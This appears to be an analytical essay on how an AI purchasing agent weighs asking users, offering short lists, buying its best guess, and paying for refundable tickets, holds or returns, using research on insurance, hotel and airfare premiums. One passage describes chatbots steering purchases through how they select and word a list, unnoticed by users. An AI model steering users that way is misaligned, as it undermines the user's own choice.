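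Alibaba added similar products, much like the list of three O'Hare flights, but those shoppers hadn't asked for suggestions. The experiment also measured sales, not whether people got what they wanted. A user who has to be in Chicago on Thursday probably won't give up just because the list has three flights. Still, the result is a reason to keep lists short for purchases the user could easily abandon.

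There are fewer studies of lists made by AI, and they don't agree. Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline in Decision Making*, had 130 people choose a song for a journey, first from memory and then from five suggestions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Choosing from the list felt easier and left people about equally satisfied. The study compared a list of five with no list, so it doesn't show that five is the right number. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), researchers shortened their list after pilot participants said six items overwhelmed them.

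*Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that people responded well to 60 options from ChatGPT, but not necessarily to 60 from a human. In five experiments on travel planning, *ChatGPT for trip planning* found a negative effect when ChatGPT narrowed down its own first list. People may dislike seeing options disappear, which is a reason for an agent to send three flights from the start and offer more on request.

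Recommending one option can also make a list easier to use. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) models someone who wants to avoid regretting their choice. In the model, extra options make this person less willing to search, for fear of starting with the wrong one, and a recommendation can restore their willingness. For the Chicago trip, the agent could mark the O'Hare flight as its best guess and briefly explain how the other two differ.

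### Approval without reading

Asking works only if users read the requests before answering. People who see many approval requests may start to accept them automatically, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Dong and colleagues cite research suggesting that people over-rely on AI partly because they weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If four out of five requests are for the right flight, it is tempting to accept them all without checking.

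In the flight example, suppose the agent asks, "Shall I book the O'Hare flight?" and a share m of users check it properly while the rest just say yes. If the agent buys the $300 non-refundable ticket after every yes, its expected loss is $60 × (1 − m). If half of users check, the expected loss is $30, so asking saves an average of $18 compared with buying the refundable ticket straight away. If only one in five checks, the expected loss is $48 and asking saves nothing. The agent should then buy the refundable ticket even after a yes.

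One reply is that agents should ask less often, so that each question deserves attention. An agent that follows Horvitz's thresholds wouldn't ask about the $9 cable, so the user might look more carefully at a question about a $300 ticket.

Another reply is that choosing from a list takes more thought than saying yes, though a careless choice from a varied list can be worse than a careless yes. Users who pick at random get an unacceptable flight 51% of the time from the varied list and 20% of the time from the three O'Hare flights. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the best list for users who pick at random is the one with the highest-scoring items. In this example, the varied list is better if fewer than about a third of users pick at random.

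Careless users may be more likely to pick the first option. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends putting the most likely option at the top and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default. A user who accepts the first flight on the list without reading gets the agent's best guess, just as if the agent hadn't asked. Careful users still benefit from the alternatives.

### Steering by selection

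However, a short list gives the agent more influence over the purchase. An agent that picks three flights out of thousands has already made most of the decision, and the order and wording of the list can decide the rest. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of its answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a query, so a confident recommendation may partly reflect chance.

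Users may not notice the influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book, some while a chatbot tried to persuade them. Those it tried to persuade were about as confident as the others that their book suited them. The promoted books may have suited them just as well, but if they didn't, asking users whether they were happy with their choice wouldn't have revealed it.

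This is a good reason not to treat a pick from a list as proof of what the user wanted, but a weaker reason not to show a list, because an agent that buys its best guess makes the whole choice itself. A list at least lets the user see that Midway was an option. The agent can further reduce its influence by saying how it chose the flights, whether anyone paid for a place on the list, and how to see other flights.

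### Users who don't want to be asked

The hardest objection to answer is that people hand over a purchase so that they don't have to think about it. Mark Nelsen of Visa told AARP that everyone will at some point find it more convenient "if you just found this and bought it for me". An agent that replies to every request with a list leaves the user with much of the work.

Operator, an early OpenAI agent, asked AARP's reporter whether a different brand of plant-based hot dogs would do. According to the same article, Operator once spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist. A question about the eggs would have been far more useful than the one about the hot dogs. This suggests that the agent should choose its questions better, though not necessarily ask more of them.

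An answer can also help with later purchases. If the user says they prefer O'Hare and the agent remembers it, the answer that saved $18 on this booking could save as much on each similar one. Over five trips, that is $90 for one $2 interruption, provided the preference doesn't change. Horvitz likewise recommends that agents remember recent interactions and keep learning from what users do.

Some users will still strongly prefer not to be interrupted. When the refundable ticket is available, even a perfect answer about the flight is worth only $48, so an agent shouldn't question someone who would pay more than that to avoid the interruption, such as a surgeon in the middle of an operation. Other users may have told the agent not to bother them, and it then has to choose between paying for a hedge and buying its best guess.

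## The case for buying the best guess

Supporters of the best guess think the agent should buy the $300 ticket without asking a question or hedging, and treat an occasional wrong purchase as a running cost.

This view depends on the agent being right most of the time. At the 20% rejection chance in the flight example, the refundable ticket saves $12 on average, so even a user who doesn't mind risk should want it. Supporters expect a good agent to be rejected much less often, and at a 5% chance the $300 ticket is clearly the better buy.

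### The refund as insurance

A refundable ticket is in effect the $300 ticket plus an insurance policy that costs $60 and pays out $360 if the user cancels. If the chance of cancellation is 5%, the average payout is $18, or 30 cents per dollar of premium. Insurers call the difference between the premium and the average payout *loading*, and it covers their expenses and profit.

Loading tends to be high on small risks because claims are frequent and each takes work to handle, as Schwarcz (2010) explains in *Insurance Demand Anomalies and Regulation*. Buyers' inattention can also keep prices high. Collins, in *Insurance*, cites an Australian regulator's 2019 finding that insurance sold alongside consumer loans paid out only about 19 cents per dollar. Customers were thinking about the loan and hardly looked at the insurance. A traveller who ticks "refundable" at checkout may be just as distracted,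 but an agent can do the calculation every time.

People have good reason to insure a house even though premiums exceed the expected loss, because losing the house could leave them so poor that every remaining dollar would matter far more. Losing $300 wouldn't make most users that poor.

### Small bets and large ones

The economist Matthew Rabin showed how little this reason for insurance can explain when the stakes are small. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000), he considers someone who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. If W is the person's wealth and U measures how much they value it, the refusal means that

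U(W + 11) − U(W) ≤ U(W) − U(W − 10).

If someone refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, the $11 is worth no more to them than the $10. On average, each dollar above their current wealth is then worth at most 10/11 as much to them as each dollar below it. If they would also refuse the bet when richer, the value of a dollar falls by another factor of 10/11 for every $11 of extra wealth. Once they are $880 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most 1/2,000 as much to them, and nobody values money like that. By the same reasoning, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 would also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

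The refundable ticket gives a similar result. Suppose the user dislikes a given dollar risk equally at every level of wealth, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. A user who would pay the $60 premium when the chance of rejection is 5% would then refuse any coin toss that could lose them $80, even for a million-dollar prize.

Economists disagree about which theories this kind of argument undermines. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem arises only if people value their total wealth, not their income. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to several rival theories. Rabin's own explanation combines *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, with a habit of judging each risk separately.

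An agent need not copy that habit. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, but almost anyone would accept a hundred such bets together, because the average total gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is only 1 in 2,300. An agent that handles all of a user's shopping can likewise consider a year of purchases together.

### What households pay for small cover

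Households often overpay to avoid small losses. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied how 50,000 American households chose their home-insurance deductible, the part of each claim the household pays. The company offered deductibles of $1,000, $500, $250 and $100, and charged higher premiums for lower deductibles. According to *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2020), 83% of the households chose a deductible below $1,000.

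Schwarcz reports that lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 cost about four times what the extra cover was worth on average. For a household with a 5% chance of a claim, that would mean paying $100 a year for cover worth $25. Sydnor calculated how much people would have to dislike risk to choose this. In most cases the level was implausibly high, even when he varied his assumptions about their wealth.

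*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) reviews later research suggesting that people inflate probabilities. Households that bought both home and car insurance chose roughly as if a 2% chance of a claim were 11%, and a 5% chance were 17%. An agent that learned this habit from human shoppers would treat a 5% chance of rejection as 17%, which is above the 16.7% threshold, so it would buy the refundable ticket to Chicago.

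But not everyone prefers a low deductible. Kunreuther and Pauly gave 811 people a choice between two health plans and told them the chance and cost of an illness. Even when the low-deductible plan was a bargain and was preselected, only 55% took it. Changing which plan was preselected shifted choices by 10 to 14 percentage points, while changing the price shifted them by at most five. Many users would probably keep whichever kind of ticket an agent selected for them, so keeping a refundable ticket is weak evidence that they want to pay for one.

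People also differ in how much small risks bother them. In *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, Cohen and Einav (2007) estimated that most drivers in their data were almost indifferent to risk at stakes of about $100, but that a substantial minority disliked even these small risks considerably. In Kunreuther and Pauly's experiment, those who chose the low deductible placed more value on peace of mind. Schwarcz thinks that buying insurance to reduce anxiety can be reasonable, so an agent should probably respect a user who asks for refundable tickets for that reason. But a refundable ticket gives no peace of mind to a user who doesn't know it is refundable.

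### Fifty purchases in a year

Suppose an agent makes 50 purchases a year at $100 each. The user has a 5% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others, and a refundable version costs 15% more. Suppose also that someone returns every unwanted item in time, which favors buying refundable versions.

An agent that always pays the premium wastes $15 on each purchase the user keeps, or $712.50 a year on average. One that never pays it loses $100 on each purchase the user rejects, or $250 on average. The probability of exactly k rejections is

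P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k purchases out of 50. The table gives the spread.

| Rejected purchases | Share of years | Loss if the agent never pays the premium | Loss if it always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | $0 | $750 |
| 1 | 20.2% | $100 | $735 |
| 2 | 26.1% | $200 | $720 |
| 3 | 22.0% | $300 | $705 |
| 4 | 13.6% | $400 | $690 |
| 5 | 6.6% | $500 | $675 |
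| 6 | 2.6% | $600 | $660 |
| 7 or more | 1.2% | $700 or more | $645 or less |

Always paying the premium gives more predictable results, with a standard deviation of $23 against $154, but the results are consistently bad. It comes out ahead only if the user rejects at least seven purchases in a year, which happens about one year in 85. The $750 saved by not paying premiums would cover seven wrong purchases. On average, the premium is worth paying only if the chance of rejection is above 13%.

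### Attention and a well-known user

Refunds also take up the user's time, since someone has to check each purchase and send back the wrong ones. If an agent makes 50 purchases a year, all of them refundable, and choosing each item would have taken the user 15 minutes, delegation saves more than twelve hours a year, but checking the purchases uses up some of that time.

This argument is weaker against a short question. At a 5% rejection chance, an answer that settled everything would save an average of $5 on a $100 purchase, while the interruption in the earlier example cost $2. Asking is better unless the item costs less than $40 at that rejection chance, or the rejection chance is below 2% at that price.

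Supporters reply that an agent with access to the user's history can get the chance that low. Suppose a user has taken an evening flight to O'Hare on each of n past trips to Chicago. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating chances from short records, the chance that the next trip will be different is 1/(n + 2). It takes 18 such trips to reach 5%, and 48 to reach 2%. Few people have flown to Chicago that many times, but many have bought the same coffee that often. The agent may need fewer past trips if it can also read the user's calendar and messages.

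Even an agent that knows the user well can't foresee every change of plan. If the agent has a 5% chance of misreading the request, and one in eight correctly chosen flights goes unused, there is a 16.9% chance that the user won't take the flight. That is just above the 16.7% threshold, so the two tickets cost almost the same on average. The case for the best guess is therefore clearer for household goods than for flights booked far ahead.

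### Losses that don't average out

In the example of 50 purchases, no single loss is above $100. Suppose instead that 49 of them cost $50 each and one costs $2,550. The average loss without refunds is still $250, but the user now has a 5% chance of losing $2,550 at once. Few users make enough purchases of that size for the losses to average out.

A loss can also be large because the user is short of money. Fels (2015), in *Mental Accounting, Access Motives, and Overinsurance*, argues that people insure modest losses partly because they fear they won't be able to pay for a replacement. In his model, even a buyer who doesn't mind risk would pay up to

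p × C + p × b × (V − C)

for full cover. Here C is the cost of a replacement, V is what the item is worth to the buyer, and b is the chance that the buyer can't afford to replace it. If a $300 flight makes possible a trip worth $1,500, and p is 5%, the cover is worth $15 to a user who could easily buy another ticket and $75 to one who couldn't. The refundable ticket costs $57 more on average, so it is worth buying if b is above 70%. But Fels also shows that cover is worth less if the buyer has to pay first and claim the money back. A refund that takes a week to arrive may come too late for this user to buy another seat.

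Mistakes that share a cause don't average out either. For example, an agent might have the wrong shoe size, or not know that the user has moved. If r is the correlation between any two mistakes and n is the number of purchases, the standard deviation of the number of wrong purchases is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)).

With 50 purchases a year at $100 each, the average yearly loss is $250 whatever the correlation between errors, r. The standard deviation is $154 if r is zero, $374 if r is 0.1 and $1,090 if r is 1. When r is 1, the user loses nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $5,000 in the other.

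How bad this is depends on how soon the user can correct the agent. If it buys one pair of shoes a month, the first pair that doesn't fit should reveal the wrong size. But if it spends an afternoon booking a flight, a hotel, a car and a concert for the wrong week, it has in effect made a single large purchase. An error in the model could affect thousands of users. Each might lose little, but a company that had promised to cover its agent's mistakes would have to pay them all at once.

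A refund doesn't make up for losses that aren't financial. If the user is flying to Chicago on Thursday for a funeral, a refundable ticket protects the fare but doesn't keep them from missing the funeral. As Schwarcz notes, most insurance has the same limit, so a home policy pays for the house but not for the distress of losing it. The agent would do better to ask when the service starts or choose a flight that arrives the day before. If missing the funeral would be as bad for the user as losing $5,000, a question that lowers the chance of missing it by one percentage point is worth $50.

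### Hedging only the exceptions

Supporters of the best guess can reply that the agent should hedge only in these cases. A theorem in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) supports them where the loss is money. If an insurer will sell any policy at a premium that depends only on the average payout, the best policy for a buyer who dislikes risk has a deductible and covers everything above it. For the same premium, cover for large losses helps this buyer more than cover for small ones.

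In the example with one $2,550 purchase, buying only that item in refundable form brings the average loss to about $486, compared with $250 for never paying the premium and $712.50 for always paying it. The extra $236 over never paying would probably be a waste for a rich user, but may be well worth it to someone with $3,000 in savings.

The agent still has to recognise the exceptions. It can see that an item costs $2,550, but if it misreads the request, it may also miss that the trip is for a funeral. A sensible precaution is to ask about the purpose of any trip that the calendar doesn't explain.

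The agent can also count its mistakes. If the chance of rejection is really 5%, the user will reject three or more of the first ten purchases only about 1% of the time. After three rejections, the agent should suspect that its estimate is too low or that its mistakes share a cause, and hedge until it finds out which.

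## What refundability costs and when it stops paying

The $60 premium in the Chicago example is made up, and the agent's choice depends heavily on it. Suppose cancelling a $300 nonrefundable ticket returns nothing. If there is a 20% chance that the user will reject the ticket, a refundable version is worth buying if it costs up to $75 more. At 10% the limit is $33, and at 5% it is $16. Real premiums fall on both sides of these limits.

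### Hotel rooms

Hotels provide the best figures, because booking sites often list the same room at a refundable and a non-refundable price. Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia (2021), in *Sticky Price for Declining Risk?*, collected about seven million room postings on Booking.com from 2,030 French and British hotels, for stays between October 30, 2017 and January 2, 2018. They compared the two prices for the same hotel, room type, night, number of guests and breakfast terms. The premium for refundability averaged about 12% to 16% of the refundable price.

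The premium for a refundable room hardly changed until about two weeks before the stay, and then it shrank only slightly. In French four-star hotels it never fell below €25, though one would expect it to approach zero as the stay nears and guests become surer of their plans.

The published version, *Sticky price for declining risk?* (2024), adds hotels in ten American and five Canadian cities, for stays between October 2019 and mid-January 2020. This brings the total to about 25 million postings from 3,511 hotels. In North America the premium was a little lower, at roughly 10% to 12%, and it didn't fall to zero either.

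If a cancelled non-refundable booking returns nothing, the break-even chance of rejection equals the premium as a share of the refundable price, (R − N)/R. A refundable room in the European sample was therefore worth buying only if the chance of rejection was above about 12% to 16%. With a premium in that range, a refundable ticket for the Chicago flight would cost $341 to $357. At a 20% chance of rejection, its expected loss would be $33 to $46, compared with $60 for the non-refundable ticket, so the agent should buy the refundable one.

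These are posted prices, so they don't show which rate guests chose. All the European hotels belonged to chains. The data also predate the pandemic, but the few later figures are similar. A New York listing from July 2022, reproduced by Lacetera and colleagues, offers a room for $415 refundable or $376 non-refundable, a premium of 9.4% of the refundable price. Hotels often take 10% off when guests give up the refund, according to Elliott Confidential's *The hidden reason your trip is suddenly nonrefundable* (2025).

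The refundable rate becomes worse value as the stay approaches, because plans become more certain but the premium stays high. Lacetera and colleagues cite a Finnish hotel chain where the chance of cancellation was 11.0% for bookings made 10 to 24 days before arrival and 2.9% for those made one to four days before. An agent has to add to this its own chance of misreading the request. At European premiums, the refundable rate is worth buying for a stay two or three weeks away if the chance of misreading is above a threshold of between 1% and 6%, depending on the hotel. For a stay in the next four days, the threshold is between 9% and 13%. An agent that misreads one request in twenty should usually pay for the refund when the stay is two or three weeks away, but not when it is within four days.

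The agent may also be able to use the refundable rate without paying the premium. It could book the New York room at $415, ask the user, and switch to the $376 rate once the user says yes. The refundable booking works as a free hold if the cheaper rate is still available at the same price. Lacetera and colleagues point this out, and cite research on hotel bookings that found no sign of guests doing it. They expect hotels would probably stop offering both rates if guests did it systematically.

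The same switch would reduce the expected loss on the $360 Chicago ticket from $48 to zero if the user answers promptly and the $300 fare is still available. If that fare has risen by $50, switching saves only $10. The agent should book the cheaper ticket before cancelling the first one, if the seller allows both bookings at once, so that the user isn't left without a ticket.

### Why the hotel premium doesn't fall

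Lacetera and colleagues think hotels keep the premium for refundable rooms high because some travellers overestimate their chance of cancelling. The same mistake may lead households to overpay for low insurance deductibles.

In Lacetera and colleagues' model, a hotel sells to some travellers who value a room at 300 and others who value it at 200, amounts typical of the four-star hotels in the sample. The first group is more likely to cancel, as business travellers are. If that group's true chance of cancelling is 8%, a traveller with biased beliefs acts as if it were about 18.5%, according to a weighting formula the model borrows from psychology. The hotel can then charge 200 for the non-refundable room and 246 for the refundable one. The biased traveller pays the extra 46, while one who knows the true chance takes the cheaper room.

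If the true chance falls to 2%, the biased traveller still acts as if it were nearly 8%, and the premium falls only to 17. If everyone judged the chances correctly, the premium would fall from 18 to 4, even with ordinary risk aversion. Overestimation therefore explains premiums of €25 much better than ordinary risk aversion alone, though the premium in the model still shrinks somewhat faster than in the data.

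Lacetera and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- The refundable price might be a decoy that makes the other price look cheap. But if hotels didn't expect to sell at the higher price, the non-refundable rate should stay low after the refundable one disappears. In the last week before arrival, it matched the previous day's refundable price in about 60% of cases in France and the United States.
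- Managers might simply neglect their prices. But about 40% of American four-star hotels changed their prices in the last four days, and only 20% changed the premium. Hotels with poor guest ratings, which may be less well managed, also showed much the same pattern as the others.
- The premium might cover the risk of an empty room, since a hotel that is full may turn guests away and then receive a cancellation. But in North America the premium was about the same whether or not a hotel seemed to be selling out.

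The last test is the weakest because the researchers had no occupancy records and had to infer which hotels were filling up from how many rooms and room types remained on the website.

Many travellers who book for themselves may pay too much for refundable rooms. A refundable room may still be worth the extra price when an agent books, because the agent also has to allow for having misread the request.

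### Flights

Airline premiums can be much higher. Escobari and Jindapon recorded the lowest one-way economy fares on Expedia for 96 non-stop flights that left on Thursday, June 22, 2006, all on American routes served by only one airline. They checked every three days, from 82 days before departure to the day before. The refundable fare averaged $494 and the non-refundable fare $328. The gap is 34% of the refundable fare, so the agent would prefer the refundable ticket only if the chance of rejection were above 34%.

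With that markup, the refundable version of the $300 Chicago ticket would cost about $453. At a 20% chance of rejection, buying it would lose $122 on average, twice as much as buying the non-refundable one. The agent would therefore be wrong to pay this premium, even though it was right to pay $60.

Unlike the hotel premium, the gap between refundable and nonrefundable fares narrowed as departure approached, mostly in the last two weeks. Escobari and Jindapon describe the gap as 211% larger seven days before departure than on the last day, and 298% larger at 16 days. Those percentages understate the change because they come from differences in logarithms, which imply gaps of about eight and twenty times the last day's.

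The gap closed because non-refundable fares rose faster than refundable ones. A late buyer paid more for either ticket, so the smaller gap doesn't give the agent a reason to wait. But if a user asks on Tuesday for a Wednesday flight, the refundable ticket may cost only a little more, so the agent should check its price even if it would have ruled that ticket out a month earlier.

Courty and Li developed most of the theory of why airlines sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets. In their model, travellers at first know only how likely they are to want the trip, and later learn what it is worth to them. When an airline offers a choice of refund terms, travellers reveal the first by which ticket they choose and the second by whether they use it.

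Their example of $600 and $1,000 tickets has equal numbers of leisure and business travellers. If the airline waited until everyone knew their plans and charged $600, it would take in an average of $450 per potential customer. With the two tickets it takes in $550. A generous refund on the cheaper ticket would undo this gain, because business travellers would buy that ticket too.

In the version of the model that Courty and Li published in 2000, an airline may even set the refund on the cheaper ticket so low that some leisure travellers fly when the trip is worth less to them than it costs the airline to carry them. The airline accepts that loss so it can charge business travellers more. A high refund premium is therefore not evidence that a cancellation is likely or would cost the airline much.

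Escobari and Jindapon use the same reasoning to split the gap into refund value and price discrimination, and they show why both parts shrink as travellers become more likely to fly. In one of their examples, business travellers have a 30% chance of flying, and the airline can charge them $800 for a refundable ticket while selling the non-refundable one for $268. If their chance of flying rises to 50%, they would rather risk losing the $268, so the airline has to cut the refundable fare to $678. Once everyone is sure to fly, a refund is worth nothing and the two fares are the same.

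In *Refundability and Price*, Moon and Watanabe (2011) found that the gap between refundable and non-refundable fares in the United States depends significantly on how much the refund option is worth and how uncertain travellers are about their plans, whatever the level of competition on the route. This supports the idea that the premium partly reflects insurance value, and isn't only a charge on people who can afford it.

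It isn't clear in theory that competition between airlines lowers the premium for a refundable ticket. In *Competition in the Presence of Individual Demand Uncertainty*, Möller and Watanabe (2013) model travellers who don't yet know whether they will prefer a Thursday or a Friday flight. They can buy a ticket now at a discount or wait until they know and pay more. Competing airlines offer larger discounts than a monopolist, because each wants to sign up customers who might later prefer its rival. Möller and Watanabe note that this choice can also be read as one between a cheap non-refundable ticket and an expensive refundable one. On that reading, competition widens the price gap, so the premiums from 2006 may not be high just because each route had a single airline.

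Recent evidence on fares is more limited. Elliott Confidential reported in 2025 that the difference between refundable and non-refundable tickets had been shrinking, but gave no figures. The travel company AllFly, in an undated article, cites a $600 ticket from Orlando to Cancun that costs $85 more if refundable. At those prices, the refundable ticket saves money on average only if the chance of cancelling is above 12%. AllFly also describes a company where two passengers in 50 cancel. Refundable tickets for all 50 would add $4,250, compared with the $1,200 lost on two unused tickets.

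The premium on that fare is about a third of the 2006 average, but one example can't show the premium on most flights. An agent needs the refundable and nonrefundable prices for the flight it is about to book, and it can usually look them up in seconds.

### Airline credit, holds and insurance

The 12% figure for the Cancun flight assumes that a cancelled ticket is worth nothing. But US airlines generally issue a credit for the full value of an unused non-refundable ticket, according to Ohio State University's staff guide *What is the difference between refundable and non‑refundable airfare?*. The traveller has to spend the credit with the same airline before it expires. If the user is sure to spend it, the refundable ticket is never cheaper. If the user would get only half the credit's value, the break-even chance rises from 12% to 22% for the Cancun flight, and from 34% to 50% for the average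 2006 fares.

The university prefers non-refundable tickets but allows refundable ones for guests, recruits and employees whose schedules often change. This fits the rule, because a guest may never fly on university business again, which makes the credit worth little, and an employee with a changeable schedule is more likely to cancel. A purchasing agent could likewise check how often the user flies with the airline and how often they have changed past trips.

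The free 24-hour cancellation period discussed earlier also applies to real bookings, under a US Department of Transportation rule that Going's *What is a Nonrefundable Airline Ticket?* explains. An agent relying on it should check that the rule covers bookings made close to departure.

A longer hold is worth its fee at a much lower chance of rejection than a refundable ticket is. If the user is certain to answer in time, paying $15 to hold the $300 fare is better than buying it outright once the chance of rejection is above 5%. If the user has only an even chance of answering in time, the threshold is 10%.

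*Cancel-for-any-reason cover* is an insurance add-on for travellers whose reason for cancelling isn't in the standard policy. An agent's wrong guess is unlikely to be in one. Elliott Confidential puts the price of the add-on at up to 12% of the trip cost, and describes one from Berkshire Hathaway Travel Protection that repays up to 50% of non-refundable payments. If f is the price and c is the share it repays, the cover pays on average when

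p > f/c.

If the cover costs 12% of the trip and refunds 50%, the threshold is a 24% chance of rejection. On the Chicago ticket, the user would pay $36 for a 20% chance of recovering $150, which is worth $30 on average. The user also needs an ordinary travel policy, which costs another 8% to 10% of the trip. If they wouldn't otherwise buy that policy, the threshold rises to between 40% and 44%. This cover is therefore a poor substitute for a refundable ticket, though it may be the only option if the seller has no refundable version.

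Sometimes the seller has no refundable option. Elliott Confidential describes a traveller who lost more than $1,000 on a hotel in Reykjavik after bad weather cancelled her flight. She hadn't realised that every room on the booking site was non-refundable. The site offered her 10% off a future booking, but she refused. An agent should check the terms on other sites before it concludes that a refundable booking isn't available, and it shouldn't count such a discount as credit unless the user would have booked there again anyway.

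Prepaying for a rental car saves 10% at best, according to Elliott Confidential, so paying at the counter is cheaper on average once the chance that the user will reject the booking is above 10%. The case for paying later is stronger in summer, because some locations run out of cars and the companies are often reluctant to refund prepaid customers even when that happens.

### Returns to shops

Shops usually include the right to return in the price, so an agent often has nothing extra to pay. But earlier research cited by Anderson and colleagues found that fashion retailers are more likely to take back regularly priced goods than clearance items. A clearance price therefore works much like a non-refundable fare. If t is what it costs to send something back, including the user's trouble, the returnable version pays when

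p > (R − N)/(R − t).

Suppose a pair of shoes costs $50 with returns or $40 as a final sale. If returns are free, the $50 option costs less on average when the chance of a return is above 20%. If each return costs $7 in postage and trouble, that threshold rises to 23%.

Anderson and colleagues used the purchases of 987 people over ten and a half years to estimate what the right to return goods is worth, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from the business school where two of the researchers worked. The right raised purchases of women's shoes by more than 50%. Its value varied between goods and also between customers, partly because some people find returns more of a nuisance than others.

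Their dollar values also imply how likely a buyer must be to reject an item before the right to return it is worth paying for. If a shop charged $15.81 for the right to return a $50 pair of women's shoes, and shoes that didn't suit were worth nothing to the buyer, the charge would break even at a 24% chance of rejection. For men's tops, at $3.19, the break-even chance is 10%. Both thresholds would be higher in practice, since a buyer can usually wear, give away or resell an item that isn't quite right.

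The estimates are for goods that people rarely buy twice. Someone who already owns the blue bath towel in Anderson and colleagues' example knows what the next one will be like. The agent can therefore take the final-sale price on a repeat order with much less risk, as long as it has the size and quantity right.

### Break-even chances compared

The table gives the rejection chance above which each kind of flexibility pays for itself. The last column applies if the user recovers half of the non-refundable price another way, such as through airline credit or resale. The figures assume that someone cancels or returns every unwanted purchase in time, and the figure for the hold also assumes an answer before it expires.

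| Purchase | What flexibility costs | Break-even chance, nothing recovered | Break-even chance, half recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago flight, three-day hold (made up) | $15 on a $300 fare | 5% | 10% |
| Rental car, 2025 | Up to 10% of the pay-later price | Up to 10% | Up to 18% |
| Men's top | $3.19 on about $29 | 10% | 18% |
| Hotel room, US and Canada, 2019–20 | 10–12% of the refundable price | 10–12% | 18–21% |
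| Orlando–Cancun flight, undated | $85 on a $600 fare | 12% | 22% |
| Hotel room, France and UK, 2017 | 12–16% of the refundable price | 12–16% | 21–28% |
| Chicago flight, refundable ticket (made up) | $60 on a $300 fare | 17% | 29% |
| Women's shoes | $15.81 on about $50 | 24% | 39% |
| Cancel-for-any-reason add-on, 2025 | Up to 12% of the trip cost, repays half | Up to 24% | Depends on the policy |
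| US flight with one airline on the route, 2006 | $166 on a $328 fare | 34% | 50% |

If there is a 20% chance that the user will reject the purchase, and a rejected purchase would be a total loss, the agent should pay for flexibility in the first seven rows. If the user can recover half the price, flexibility is clearly worth paying for only with the hold, the rental car and the men's top. At a 5% chance of rejection, the hold just breaks even and none of the refundable versions is worth buying at the listed prices, except perhaps a rental car where prepaying saves very little.

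## Whether refundable purchases get undone

The break-even chances so far assume that someone cancels or returns every unwanted purchase in time. If the user never notices that the agent booked the wrong airport, or notices but puts off cancelling for too long, the user loses $360 on the refundable ticket instead of $300.

The refundable ticket costs R − N more at the start. In exchange, the buyer gets R back if the ticket turns out to be unwanted and someone cancels it, which happens with probability p × a, where a is the undo rate. If the non-refundable ticket earns no credit, the refundable one is cheaper on average when

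p × a × R > R − N

which rearranges to

p > (R − N)/(a × R).

At an undo rate of 75%, the refundable Chicago ticket is worth buying only if the chance of rejection is above 22.2%, up from 16.7% when someone catches every mistake. The agent estimates that chance at 20%, so the refundable ticket now loses $6 on average instead of saving $12.

| Undo rate | Break-even rejection chance | Average loss on the $360 refundable ticket at p = 20% | Average loss on the $300 non-refundable ticket at p = 20% |
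|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% | $48 | $60 |
| 90% | 18.5% | $55 | $60 |
| 83% | 20% | $60 | $60 |
| 75% | 22.2% | $66 | $60 |
| 50% | 33.3% | $84 | $60 |

At a 20% chance of rejection, the premium is worth paying only if someone cancels at least five in six unwanted tickets. The same rule applies to other refundable purchases. If a refundable hotel room breaks even at a 12% chance of rejection when guests cancel every unwanted booking, it breaks even at 16% when they cancel three in four.

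Unlike a refundable purchase, a hold ends by itself if nobody acts. With steady fares and an undo rate of 75%, the $15 hold is better than buying at once if the chance of a reply in time is above 25%, compared with 31% when the undo rate was 100%.

### How often people cancel what they don't want

The undo rate is the share of unwanted purchases that buyers return. Shops' return rates don't measure this, because they count returns as a share of all purchases. To calculate the undo rate, researchers need to know how many people kept something they would rather have sent back.

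*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates something similar by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a subscriber's card. A subscription normally renews if the customer does nothing, but after a replacement the customer usually has to enter the new card details to keep it. If many more people leave in those months, some of them had probably been paying for a service they no longer wanted.

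A study examined about 635,000 subscriptions to ten American services, using records from a large card network. In a typical month, the share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by 2 percentage points. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month. From this pattern, the study estimated that subscribers had an average 18% chance of actively deciding whether to continue in a given month, ranging from about 4% to 50% between services. Inattention raised the sellers' revenue by an average of 87%.

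A second model, in which customers pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, fits the data nearly as well. Einav and his colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, though they describe the evidence as circumstantial. A purchasing agent can help someone who has forgotten by sending a reminder, but if the person dislikes the cancellation process, the agent needs to cancel for them.

If a buyer has an 18% chance each month of noticing an unwanted subscription, the chance of having noticed it reaches 75% after seven months. With only one month to cancel, the undo rate would be 18%, and the refundable Chicago ticket would be worth buying only if the rejection chance were above 93%. An 18% undo rate is surely too pessimistic for a flight, because travellers look at their tickets before they leave. A small monthly charge is much easier to miss than a flight booking or a pair of shoes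 in the wrong size.

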